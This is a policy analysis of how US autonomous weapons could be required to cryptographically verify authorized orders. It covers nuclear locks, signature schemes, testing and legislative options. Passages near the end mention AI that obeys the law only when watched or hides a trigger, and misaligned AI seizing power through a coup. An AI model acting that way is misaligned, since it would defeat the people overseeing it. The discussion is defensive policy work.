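The planned Autonomous Warfare Command raises a more basic question about who is responsible for a weapon. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and the November 30 memo that Vincent obtained sets October 1, 2027 as the target for it to begin operating. The organizers planned to discuss its acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December and send the President a nominee for commander by January 7. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, they wrote, the Secretary "can delegate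 available authorities as necessary." Congress may be willing to pass it, since the Senate committee's June draft already recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

The 2023 text requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to submit weapons for review, but it doesn't name the new command, which didn't exist yet. If the new command buys its own drones, the updated directive should explicitly require its commander to submit them. Otherwise the command and the services could each assume that the other had done it. The directive also relies on commanders to keep each weapon within the terms of its approval, so a command that both buys and uses weapons would be policing itself. Special Operations Command already combines these roles, but the new command would do so for far more autonomous weapons.

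A shortage of reviewers makes mistakes more likely, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon has broken its rules. The closest thing to evidence of that is a GAO report from October 2026. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reported for NPR that, according to Pentagon officials, the department's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow its own AI guidelines. Some of the projects GAO examined were for target recognition.

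Those guidelines overlap with the directive, which requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's AI principles, so a weapon program that neglects the guidelines could also violate the directive. But a program can neglect the guidelines without skipping a senior review, and a tool that only helps a gunner recognize tanks wouldn't need one. GAO could check whether the weapon programs it has already studied skipped a required review by asking each one for its written exemption determination or its senior approval.

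## How a weapon could check that an order is authorized

Even a perfect senior review can't stop a crew from launching a weapon without orders. The weapon or its control software could prevent this by blocking the use of force until it has confirmed an order from someone with the authority to give it. This check could be called machine-checked command authorization, and the US military has used a simple form of it on nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

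### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the correct code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) says the links should stop enemy countries, terrorists, allies, and American troops who have gone rogue or are acting under pressure. The worry about allies came first. One weapons designer thought that bypassing a link should be about as hard as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end."

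By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons among NATO forces in Europe, and allied troops would have delivered some of them in a war. President Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. American officials wanted locks to guard against an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one." Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

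Kennedy's science adviser set out the options, with costs and installation dates, in a memo of May 29, 1962 (Wiesner (1962), in *Permissive Action Links*). Eight days later Kennedy chose one of them in an order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands or bound for them. The order covered weapons in both American and allied hands, so it also addressed the danger of a rogue American crew.

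Many officers worried about the opposite failure, a lock that wouldn't open in a war. If an attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, or cut its communications, crews could have working weapons but no way to arm them. Kennedy's order didn't cover long-range missiles based in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding on locks for one of these, the Minuteman, until officials had considered a feasibility report (Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963)).

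Minuteman missiles were given coded launch controls, but Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later said that the Air Force kept the code at eight zeros until 1977 so that it would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Cryptographers were still arguing about the story in a 2025 mailing-list thread that Bellovin (2025) joined in *When your security is too secure*. One participant thought the generals hadn't trusted the system, and another replied that "trust" was the wrong word. If Blair was right, the Air Force deliberately left the lock ineffective for years.

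The Navy's missile submarines went without such locks for even longer. A submarine on patrol may be hard to contact, so the Navy relied on rules that required several officers to act together. It reportedly waited until the 1990s to add a code that the crew must receive from outside the submarine.

Submarine crews were applying a version of the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or carries out a critical step. Each must have enough training to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule protects against one disloyal or unstable person but not against two who cooperate. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction on the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, also bars people with access to secret information about ways to bypass a weapon's protections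 from serving on a two-person team that can reach a weapon.

The same instruction contains four "surety standards". The Pentagon must take measures to:

- keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion
- prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority"
- prevent people or faults from doing so inadvertently
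- prevent unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorized use of a weapon.

According to the Pentagon press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed substantively since 1960. If so, the Pentagon had a rule against unauthorized arming about two years before Kennedy ordered the locks. The rule specified a result, which engineers and commanders could achieve with guards, procedures, locks or a combination.

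The 2024 instruction defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, with no "absolute assurance" that it won't happen. Measures for controlling use may "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, so a lock can be worthwhile even if it only delays a thief until troops arrive.

A coded lock suits nuclear weapons partly because the President alone can authorize their use. The lock doesn't need to check who typed the code, what the target is or when the order expires. In conventional forces, many officers can order attacks, each within different limits. If one code unlocked an attack drone for any purpose, anyone who learned it could use the drone to attack anything within range. A conventional weapon would need an order whose issuer, target and expiry time a machine can check.

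### How a commander could sign an order

A digital signature could protect those details. Each officer who may give orders has a pair of linked keys, which are very long numbers. The private key stays secret, usually inside a smart card or similar device, and the public key can go to anyone. When the officer signs an order, a computer uses the private key and the exact text to calculate the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the text.

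If an enemy intercepts the order and changes "six" to "nine", the signature check fails. It also fails if the enemy attaches the signature to a different order, because the signature is valid only for the original text. Hiding the order from eavesdroppers requires encryption as well as a signature.

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) specifies ML-DSA, a "post-quantum" signature that should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. According to the standard, a valid signature is also evidence, even to an outsider, that the holder of the private key signed the message. This would help investigators, because an officer would find it hard to deny having given a signed order.

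The weapon also needs a record of whose public key it is using and what that person may order. A certificate, which is a statement signed by someone more senior that connects a public key to a person or office, can provide both. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Massimo, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use ML-DSA in the certificates common on the internet. Those certificates mainly establish identity, so the military would have to add the limits of each officer's authority.

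For an attack drone, the process might work like this:

1. Before deployment, technicians store the public key of the regional combatant command in a protected part of the drone's memory.
2. The command signs a certificate for a division commander, who signs one for a brigade commander. Each certificate lists the weapons, targets, area and dates that its holder may authorize. Commanders can pass on some or all of their authority, but no more than they have.
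3. The brigade commander fills in an order, reads it on the screen in plain language and signs it with a card and a PIN. For riskier missions, the software could demand a second officer's signature, as a digital version of the two-person rule.
4. The drone checks the signature on the order and then on each certificate, working back to the key in its memory. It also checks that the order names this drone and has a new serial number, so that nobody can reuse yesterday's order.
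5. The drone compares the limits. The order must fit inside the brigade commander's certificate, which must fit inside the division commander's.
6. In flight, the drone compares each possible target with the order. If everything matches, it attacks. If something doesn't, it refuses, or asks for a new order if it has a working link.
7. The drone records every check and its result in a log and sends a copy home when it can.

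The check could instead run on the control station that launches the drone. That would be cheaper, and one computer could serve many drones. But anyone who could send commands directly to the drone could bypass the check.

### A worked strike order

Suppose a colonel commanding a brigade wants to destroy enemy rocket launchers with a reusable drone that carries eight small missiles. The signed order allows up to six engagements against one class of vehicle, tracked rocket launchers, between 14:00 and 16:00. The permitted area is the square from 40 to 50 kilometers east and 20 to 30 kilometers north on the map grid. Because the order describes a class of vehicle, the Army would have needed senior review to field the drone.

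The drone finds two launchers:

| Check | First launcher | Second launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Valid | Valid |
| Engagements already used | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Vehicle class | Tracked rocket launcher | Tracked rocket launcher |
| Time | 14:35 | 15:10 |
| Position | 43.2 km east, 27.8 km north | 50.4 km east, 26.1 km north |
| Result | Accept | Refuse |

The second launcher is 400 meters outside the eastern edge of the square. It may be as valuable a target as the first, but the colonel didn't authorize an attack there.

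If the drone has a link, it can report the launcher and ask for a new order. Suppose the colonel's certificate covers the area out to 60 kilometers east. The colonel can then sign an order with a wider box, and the drone can attack. If the launcher were at 61 kilometers, the colonel's signature on an order would still be genuine, but the drone should refuse the order because the colonel has no authority there. The division commander would have to sign the order or give the colonel a broader certificate.

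The drone's estimate of its own position may be wrong, so a careful designer would shrink the permitted square by the largest likely error. If that error is 500 meters, the drone should also reject a launcher that appears to be 300 meters inside the boundary. The first launcher is at least 2.2 kilometers from every edge, so it would still pass.

The limit of six is harder to enforce with several drones. If the colonel sent the same order to two drones that couldn't communicate with each other, each could make six attacks, for a total of 12. The order would have to divide the limit between them, for example by allowing each drone three attacks.

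### How long a signature takes to send

A new order to a weapon in flight has to travel by radio, and post-quantum signatures are large. The National Security Agency, which sets cryptographic rules for military systems, requires ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, for general-purpose signatures at every classification level (NSA). Its signature is 4,627 bytes (37,016 bits) long in NIST's standard.

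The 37,016-bit signature takes 15.4 seconds to send at 2.4 kilobits per second, roughly what a slow long-range radio can carry, and 0.37 seconds at 100 kilobits per second. A common older type of signature, based on elliptic curves, is 96 bytes (768 bits) long and takes about a third of a second even on the slow link.

Certificates add to the message's size, since each must contain at least a public key of 2,592 bytes and a signature of 4,627 bytes. A signed order sent with two certificates therefore needs at least 19,065 bytes, which would take about 64 seconds on the slow link and 1.5 seconds on the fast one. Jamming would increase these times, because the sender would have to repeat lost data. Loading the certificates before takeoff would shorten the transmission, since only the order and its signature would have to be sent later.

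A fifteen-second delay hardly matters for a drone that circles for hours. It would be far too long for a Patriot battery with a missile on the way, but a commander could sign an order at the start of a shift that allowed the battery to shoot down incoming missiles for the next eight hours. The battery would verify the order once and then only have to check each target against the order's limits.

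Cancellations are more urgent, and designers could use a shorter proof for them. If headquarters and the drone share a secret key, a 32-byte code can authenticate a message, and the slow link could carry the code in about a tenth of a second. But someone who captured the drone might extract the key and send false cancellations to every drone that used the same one, so each drone should have its own key.

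### Authentic, authorized and lawful

A soldier who receives an order may reasonably ask whether it is authentic, whether the sender had the authority to give it, and whether it is lawful. A machine can answer some of these questions much better than others.

The drone is best at checking authenticity. If the signature is valid and nobody has broken the signature scheme, someone used the colonel's private key to sign exactly this text. But the drone can't verify that this person was the colonel. An aide may have borrowed the card and learned the PIN. The colonel may also have signed under threat, or after a convincing fake video call from a general. NIST warns that signatures also require assurance of identity and of who possesses the private key, and those assurances depend on people and procedures.

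A weapon can check whether an order is authorized only as far as someone has written the limits of that authority in terms its software can use. Limits on area, time, vehicle class and number of attacks are easy to write this way. But rules of engagement may also let forces fire at vehicles that show hostile intent, which is harder to specify, or require a general's approval if planners expect many civilian deaths. A drone can check that the general signed, but not whether the estimate of civilian deaths the general received was honest.

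Someone also has to turn broad orders into these limits. President Trump's message to start the Iran campaign named no target, area or time, so no drone could have acted on it directly. Officers lower in the chain of command would have had to write the certificates, and they could make mistakes. If a staff officer typed 600 kilometers instead of 60, the drone would enforce a 600-kilometer limit.

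Such a check mostly can't determine whether an order is lawful. The software could refuse to attack any coordinates on a list of hospitals and schools, or any type of target that lawyers had ruled out for that weapon. These safeguards are useful, but the law of war also requires people to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, which depends on facts that may not be in the order. If a colonel orders an attack on an occupied apartment building that fits the permitted class and area, every signature will be valid even if the expected harm to civilians makes the attack unlawful.

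A crew that fires at an enemy radar without permission may hit a lawful target but has no authority to attack it. Requiring a signed order would help prevent that attack, but not the one on the apartment building. It could make the attack on the building more likely if the crew saw a green "VALID" on the screen and stopped thinking, much as the Patriot crew in 2003 trusted its computer's warning. A better display would read "signed by the brigade commander, within area and time limits", because the machine has established only that.

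### Lost links and stolen keys

The drone can verify an order without a radio link, because it already has the key, the certificates and the text, but it needs a link to learn that something has changed, such as a ceasefire. If jamming blocks the cancellation, the drone could keep attacking until the order expires at 16:00. With a 30-minute order, the drone would stop sooner, but it would need a new order every half hour, and an enemy could stop it from attacking by jamming the link.

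The order could include an instruction for this case, such as "if you lose contact for 20 minutes, stop attacking." That might suit the rocket-launcher mission but not a drone mission deep in jammed territory. An enemy could also defeat the area limit without changing the order. If false satellite signals make the drone calculate its position as a kilometer west of its true one, it may accept targets outside the square.

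A stolen private key is more dangerous than a lost communications link, because a thief can use it to sign orders that look exactly like the owner's. Storing the key on a card that it can't be read from makes it harder to copy. If an order requires two signatures, a thief must steal two cards. Certificates that narrowly limit what each key can authorize also limit the damage, because a thief with the colonel's key still couldn't order attacks beyond 60 kilometers east.

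Once officers notice a theft, they can revoke the certificate by putting it on a signed list of certificates that weapons should no longer trust. They would do the same if the Army relieved the colonel of command. But a drone that is out of contact won't receive the list. Suppose a thief takes the key at 14:10 and headquarters revokes the certificate at 14:20, but jamming keeps the revocation from reaching the drone. If the thief gets close enough to send the drone a forged order at 14:40, the drone will obey.

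Certificates that expire every day would reduce this risk without a revocation list, but the whole force would depend on the headquarters that renews them. An enemy who destroyed that headquarters could leave brigades with working drones and no valid certificates. This is the officers' fear from 1962, applied to conventional weapons. The command could prepare reserve certificates, but it would have to guard those too.

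Crews under attack might also need to fire when every authorized commander is dead or out of reach. An emergency override would let them do so, but it would also become the easiest way to bypass the authorization check. Designers could limit the override to defensive fire, require two people to activate it, and have it create a record that the crew can't erase. A crew could still misuse the override, but investigators could find out from the record.

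### Captured weapons and misidentified targets

A captured drone should contain only public keys for checking attack orders, which nobody can use to forge a signature. This is safer than a shared code, which could expose other weapons if an enemy extracted it from one. However, an enemy with physical access to the drone could replace the stored key or remove the check from the software.

Designers can make this harder with chips that run only unaltered software. A cheap drone would still be difficult to protect as thoroughly as a nuclear warhead, whose designers could build the lock deep into the weapon. The protection also matters less for a drone, because an army that captures one attack drone probably already has thousands, while someone who gets a nuclear weapon working gains a terrible new ability. For conventional weapons, the check would be more useful against false orders and unauthorized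 launches by one's own side than against an enemy who captures the weapon.

The log needs protection as well, because it could show a captor which officers gave orders, where they expected to find targets and which orders the drone rejected. The drone could encrypt each entry with headquarters' public key. It could then keep adding entries, but neither the drone nor its captor could read the earlier ones.

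None of these checks help if the drone misidentifies a target. In the worked example, the drone compared the order with its own conclusion that the vehicle was a rocket launcher. If the first vehicle was actually a crane truck, the drone attacked a civilian even though the signature, area, time and count were all correct. The same problem arises when people choose the target from bad information. If the missile that hit the Iranian school followed an order based on an outdated database entry, the order would almost certainly have passed a signature check.

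Afterward, investigators could at least use the log to see that the order was genuine and that the error came from the drone's camera software or from the database.

### Choosing a signature after December 2026

If an enemy can forge signatures, the drone will accept false orders even if commanders guard their keys well. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased AI models. They didn't name the affected algorithms. They said the findings weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA.

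Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing, and he warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Most older digital signatures use one of those two methods. Prince's warning isn't official confirmation, but it would be foolish to design a new weapon that relied on either method alone.

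From January 1, 2027, new national security acquisitions must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). For the Pentagon's signed orders, that points to ML-DSA-87, even though its signature takes 15 seconds to send over a slow link.

An enemy can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it years later. *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the group that sets internet standards, explains that forging a signature, by contrast, is useful only while someone still trusts the public key. Forging an order that has already expired gains an enemy little. But a missile may sit in a warehouse for 20 years with the same public key in its memory, and an enemy who learns to forge signatures for that key in 2040 could give the missile new orders.

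There are also some doubts about ML-DSA. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a separate quantum attack on module lattices, the kind of mathematical structure ML-DSA uses. The attack matters mainly in theory so far. The computation it needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers expected as one measure of the structure's size increases, but ML-DSA keeps that measure fixed at 256 and gets its extra strength in another way.

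The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest version of ML-DSA. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standard to do nothing for now. The review group expects researchers to improve the attack but can't yet tell whether the improvements will threaten real systems.

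The group recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining signatures that rest on different mathematics, and making each one easy to replace. An enemy would have to break both methods to forge an order, but the combined signature would take longer to send. An elliptic-curve signature would add only 96 bytes, though it might provide little protection if Prince's warning is right.

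A short post-quantum signature would be very attractive for slow radios, but a new design can fail quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack, found with the company's AI, that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate with much shorter signatures than ML-DSA. The attack affected no production system, and it is much better to find such a weakness before a weapon depends on the scheme.

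Being able to replace the signature method later may therefore matter more than picking the best one now. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the NSA warned some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. That could include a drone whose signature method is fixed in a chip.

A drone that accepts software updates can switch signature methods, but it has to verify the update, and it shouldn't use the failed method to do so. The NSA also approves two signature methods for software, LMS and XMSS, that rely on hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, rather than on lattices. If the drone used ML-DSA for orders and LMS for updates, technicians could still safely install a replacement after someone broke ML-DSA. They would have to reach every drone, including those in storage, before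 the enemy did.

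## Whether acquisition rules could require authorization checks

The 2023 directive doesn't require a weapon to check that it has a valid order, though some of its clauses come close. The Pentagon could add the requirement in a paragraph or two. Senators, an advocacy group and legal scholars have proposed related rules on supervision, time to decide and obedience to the law, but none would require proof of an order, so any wording for such a rule is hypothetical.

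### The clauses that come closest

Suppose an Air Force crew launches the radar-hunting drone at an enemy radar without its commander's approval. The crew has the right training, and the drone works perfectly. Five clauses in the Department of Defense's text bear on this launch, but none would stop it:

| Subject of the clause | What it requires | Why the crew could still launch |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures suited to the danger of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" | The crew may operate the drone and is using it as designed |
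| Auditing | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain | Auditors can study how the drone found the radar, but nothing requires a record of who ordered the launch |
| Time and area | A drone that can't keep to its limits must stop or get more operator input | The crew enters the limits and can supply the input |
| Conduct | People who authorize, direct or operate weapons must follow the rules of engagement | The duty falls on the crew, and the drone doesn't have to check |
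| Fielding review | A demonstration that the weapon and its training allow people to follow those rules | A drone that allows people to follow the rules can also allow them to break the rules |

The clause on interference looks the most promising because it uses the word "unauthorized". The glossary doesn't define "unauthorized parties", but the phrase most naturally means outsiders, such as hackers or enemy troops who have captured a drone. A lawyer could argue that a crew without an order is also unauthorized, but it would be harder to argue that the crew is "interfering" with a drone by operating it exactly as the designers intended.

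The duty to minimize failures that lead to unintended engagements doesn't seem to cover this strike, though the lawyer might also cite it because no commander intended the strike. The directive defines a failure as a loss of function or an inability to perform as designed. It lists human error among the causes, but a deliberate launch isn't an error.

The clause on time and area has a similar weakness. If the drone reaches its 14:00 limit and prompts the crew for more input, they can enter 18:00. The directive defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, so the crew would qualify even without orders.

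Two officials could start to close this gap without a new directive. The Under Secretary for Policy may issue guidance on carrying out the directive and could use it to state that "unauthorized parties" includes crews acting without orders. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees standards for developmental testing, which must particularly address interference by such parties. That official could add a test for unauthorized launches. But a program office could fairly object that the guidance goes beyond the directive's text, and the next under secretary could withdraw it, so an explicit rule would be better.

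### What the rule could say

The rule's place in the directive would matter almost as much as its wording. If it appeared only in the list of findings for senior review, it would not cover exempt weapons, and the Deputy Secretary could waive it. A duty in the directive's general policy on weapon design would cover exempt weapons too and would still apply after a waiver. Reviewers would then check that the military service had carried it out.

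In plain words, the rule could have three parts:

- In the general policy, a weapon or the equipment that launches it must not use force until it has verified a current order from someone with authority to give that order. It must also keep to the order's limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks.
- Before formal development, the reviewers must find that the design does this. They must also find that the service has decided what the weapon will do if communications fail, if someone steals a key or if crews can't reach an authorized commander.
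- Before fielding, the reviewers must find that independent testers tried to make the finished weapon attack without a valid order and couldn't. They must also find that the weapon accepts valid orders quickly enough for its missions.

The first part mentions launch equipment because a full check inside every small missile could cost too much. The directive already ties some safeguards to the potential consequences of a mistaken attack or of interference, and this rule could do the same. A drone that spends six hours searching for targets over enemy territory needs a thorough check, but for a short-range missile on a fighter jet, checking the order when the ground crew loads the missile might be enough.

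The rule should also state the required result and let engineers choose the method, as the standards for nuclear weapons do. If it named a particular digital signature algorithm, the Pentagon would have to amend the directive whenever researchers broke the one it named.

The second part may be the most useful because it would force the Air Force to settle early, while the design was still easy to change, whether a crew under attack may fire without a signed order. If the Air Force waited until the drone was finished, it would probably add a hastily designed override that any crew member could use.

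### Who would test it and what would count as failure

The services and the Pentagon's testing offices could test authorization checks along with the rest of a weapon, with help from the National Security Agency on the cryptography. The people who try to defeat the checks should not work for the program that built them, because its staff want the weapon to pass.

The check can wrongly accept an order or wrongly refuse one.

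Testers can cheaply check whether the drone's software accepts invalid orders, because they don't have to fly the drone. They can run a million forged, expired or altered orders through the software in a laboratory. The software should fail if it accepts even one, since a correct program would reject them all. But a million routine forgeries might all miss a weakness that a clever attacker would find, so the testers also need skilled attackers with full knowledge of the design.

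Testing should also cover misuse by insiders. The Air Force could give a trained crew its normal access to the drone and a week to try to launch it without an order. The drone would fail the test if the crew succeeded, or if the crew could use the emergency override without leaving a record.

Wrong refusals need a different standard, because no radio or computer works every time. If testers sent 300 valid orders under realistic jamming and the drone refused none, they could be 95 percent confident that the true refusal rate was below 1 percent, provided the trials were independent. A 1 percent rate might be tolerable for a planned raid but far too high for a weapon that protects a ship. Each program would have to set its own limit before the tests began.

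A drone could pass this test by accepting a genuine order and still misidentify its target. Reviewers should keep the results separate from those of target identification tests, because a perfect score on checking signatures could otherwise make a drone that identifies targets poorly look safe.

### Directive, statute or contract

The Pentagon or Congress could impose the rule in three ways:

| Vehicle | Speed | Durability | Reach |
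|---|---|---|---|
| Revised directive | Possibly months, if the Deputy Secretary wants it | Until a later Deputy Secretary replaces it | Every part of the Pentagon, but no other agency and no company directly |
| Statute | Usually a year or more | Until Congress changes it, unless it has an expiry date | Any federal agency Congress chooses |
| Contract terms | As soon as the next contract | For the life of the contract, unless both sides amend it | The supplier's products under that contract |

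A revised directive is the obvious place to start requiring authorization checks. NSPM-11 has already ordered an update that makes the Pentagon adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command, and an authorization check would provide a way to test whether they do. The memorandum also requires an annual review, so officials could correct a badly written rule within a year, though they could also quietly delete the rule in that time.

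Contracts can bind companies, which a directive can't. The Pentagon could refuse to accept or pay for a drone that lacked the authorization check. Anthropic tried to limit what the Pentagon did with Claude, but here the Pentagon itself would want the restriction and would hold the keys. A supplier that kept a key might be able to block an attack, which NSPM-11 forbids. A contract also wouldn't cover drones already in storage or weapons that the government builds itself, and the parties could drop the term without telling anyone else.

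Only a statute would bind the Secretary of Defense. Congress could refuse to fund the fielding of any weapon that lacked an authorization check, with an exception for emergencies, and require a report each time the exception was used. But Congress is slow to fix technical mistakes. The best combination is probably a short statute that states the result, a directive that sets out the tests, and contracts that specify the hardware. If only one were possible, the statute would protect best against a leader who wanted to remove the check, but the directive would be easier to get right.

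### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a statute on a different part of the problem, the time a person has to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The statute would require at least five seconds. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, if they notified Congress, and defensive weapons that must fire without delay would be exempt.

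The group argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time helps less. Its sources include a laboratory study of automated driving, where a driver who looks up has to work out where the other cars are. But an operator may have to work out whether a truck is carrying soldiers or farm workers, which can easily take longer than seven seconds.

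The group's proposal of five seconds also conflicts with its own claim that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an operator has ten seconds or less. Even the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each Lavender target left them almost no time to investigate. The group concedes that time isn't enough without training, good displays and a culture in which operators question the machine.

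Its better argument is that the statute would shift the burden of proof. A person would normally decide on each attack, and a commander who wanted full autonomy would have to justify it. That would be a real change from the directive, which lets the Pentagon field autonomous weapons for general use once senior officials have approved them. However, the statute would let operational commanders waive the requirement for a human decision, and they are under the most pressure to do so. The directive's own waiver requires the Deputy Secretary's approval.

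A minimum decision time wouldn't stop the rogue crew, who could wait five seconds and then approve an attack that nobody had ordered. An authorization check addresses that problem, but a commander could still sign an order in one second without reading it. The two rules would also have different effects in jammed environments, which the group calls both the strongest case for autonomy and the place where errors are most dangerous, since nobody can step in. A five-second minimum would rule out the radar-hunting drone there unless a commander waived the rule. An authorization check would allow the mission, because the drone can verify its order before takeoff.

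The group's second proposal could support either rule. It would require AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a standard document that lists the training data, known failures, and suitable and unsuitable uses. That document could also describe how a weapon verifies orders. But the Pentagon often pays a company to develop a drone that doesn't exist yet, so the company could certify only a design or a prototype. The fielding review would still have to test the finished weapon.

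### Soldiers who refuse and machines that obey

The danger discussed so far is a crew that acts without its commander. Research on AI and the concentration of power examines how commanders, presidents and others might use obedient machines to take or keep power.

A would-be dictator can't seize a country without the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and officials, and some of them may refuse. Even the expectation that they will refuse can prevent an attempt. If machines do the same work and obey whoever controls them, far fewer people have to agree. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, warns that a small group could use AI to seize power.

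O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, illustrate the difference between human soldiers and AI agents with a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*. A president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Whether or not the president has immunity, the commandos have a legal duty to refuse, and they could face prosecution if they obey. A team of AI agents trained only for loyalty would not fear prison. The paper calls such agents "AI henchmen".

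If a plan needs 500 soldiers, each of them has a chance to refuse, leak it or fail to turn up. Soldiers are an imperfect safeguard, since many have carried out massacres on orders, but if one officer can carry out the same plan with 500 drones, only that officer has the chance to refuse or leak it.

This argument doesn't depend on very advanced AI. The radar-hunting drone cannot judge who should govern, and it would attack a domestic target just as it would a foreign one if its software recognized the target and its limits allowed the attack. Any refusal has to come from the people who sign its orders and launch it. The danger grows as each of those people controls more drones.

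O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want the government to use "law-following" AI, which would refuse to break a core set of laws even when its superiors told it to. As a condition of funding, Congress could require agencies to prove through a specified evaluation that an AI system obeys the law before they deploy it. They focus on domestic powers such as surveillance, policing and prisons, but the reasoning also applies to weapons.

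The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarize objections from a meeting of more than 40 scholars. One was that treating AI as having legal duties could distract attention from its developers. Supporters answer that it clarifies developers' responsibilities, because they would have to ensure that the agents they create obey the law. Few participants disputed that lawsuits and prosecutions would deter government AI less than they deter human officials, which is the main reason for designing AI to obey the law.

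The technical objections are harder to answer. The law of war requires judgments about military advantage that nobody has reduced to a calculation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an overcautious weapon might wrongly refuse a lawful target and endanger the soldiers depending on it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that an AI system might obey the law only while being watched, or might have a hidden trigger phrase that switches off its restraint. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, critically examines the legal status they propose for AI and the technical feasibility of aligning it to the law.

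An authorization check avoids most of these difficulties because it is much simpler. Ordinary software can check a signature, a map position and a time without understanding proportionality, and nobody has to decide whether a drone can have legal duties. The check could work very well against a colonel who tried to seize the capital with a brigade's drones. If the colonel's certificate covered only a region overseas, the drones would not attack any target at home.

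The check could also help protect against the AI itself. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that attempting such a coup would make it easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to carry it out and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. The check would offer no protection if the same software planned attacks and held the signing keys, so people should hold the keys on separate devices that the planning software can't operate.

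### When the leader holds the keys

The most serious objection is that an authorization check strengthens whoever controls the keys. If a president signs an unlawful order, the signature is genuine and the certificates are valid, so the drones carry it out. The check may even make such an order harder to resist, because headquarters could cancel the certificates of every officer who objected, and their drones would stop working for them within minutes if the radio links held. Without the check, those officers could keep their drones and perhaps use them to resist.

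Whether quick cancellation is good depends on who is in the right. A democratic government would want it during a mutiny, but the software can't distinguish a mutiny from lawful resistance to a coup.

The rule could reduce this danger by requiring several people to approve an attack. For example, if launching 500 drones required signatures from a general, a colonel and the crew as well as the president's key, any of them could block the attack by refusing to sign. The rule could forbid any single key, including the President's, from releasing a weapon. It could also require that drones accept a replacement officer's certificate only after a delay, or only if two commands had signed it, so that a leader couldn't replace an officer who refused and launch the attack the same night.

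Each extra signature takes time, and an officer could withhold one to block a lawful order for political reasons. But officers can already refuse orders, and they risk a court-martial if the order was lawful. Extra signatures would roughly preserve today's arrangement, in which an order passes through many people. One signature at the start of a shift should be enough for defense against incoming missiles, while several would be sensible for attacks inside the United States.

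A rule that limited the President's own key would raise a constitutional question, because the President commands the armed forces. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as unresolved the similar question of whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the President's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, though they think there are good arguments that it wouldn't. Congress would probably have a stronger legal position if it set conditions on which weapons it pays for than if it restricted which orders a president may give. But the President could veto the bill, and a determined leader with physical control of the drones could order technicians to remove the check. Removing it would take time and the technicians' cooperation, and a technical rule can offer little more protection than that against the top commander.

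### Other objections to a mandate

Delay and jamming are weaker objections to this rule than to most others, because a weapon can verify its order before launch. The main difficulty arises when a mission changes after takeoff, because a jammed drone may then have to leave a valuable target alone. That is a military disadvantage, but the 2023 text already requires weapons to stay within their intended limits, so the check would mostly enforce an existing restriction.

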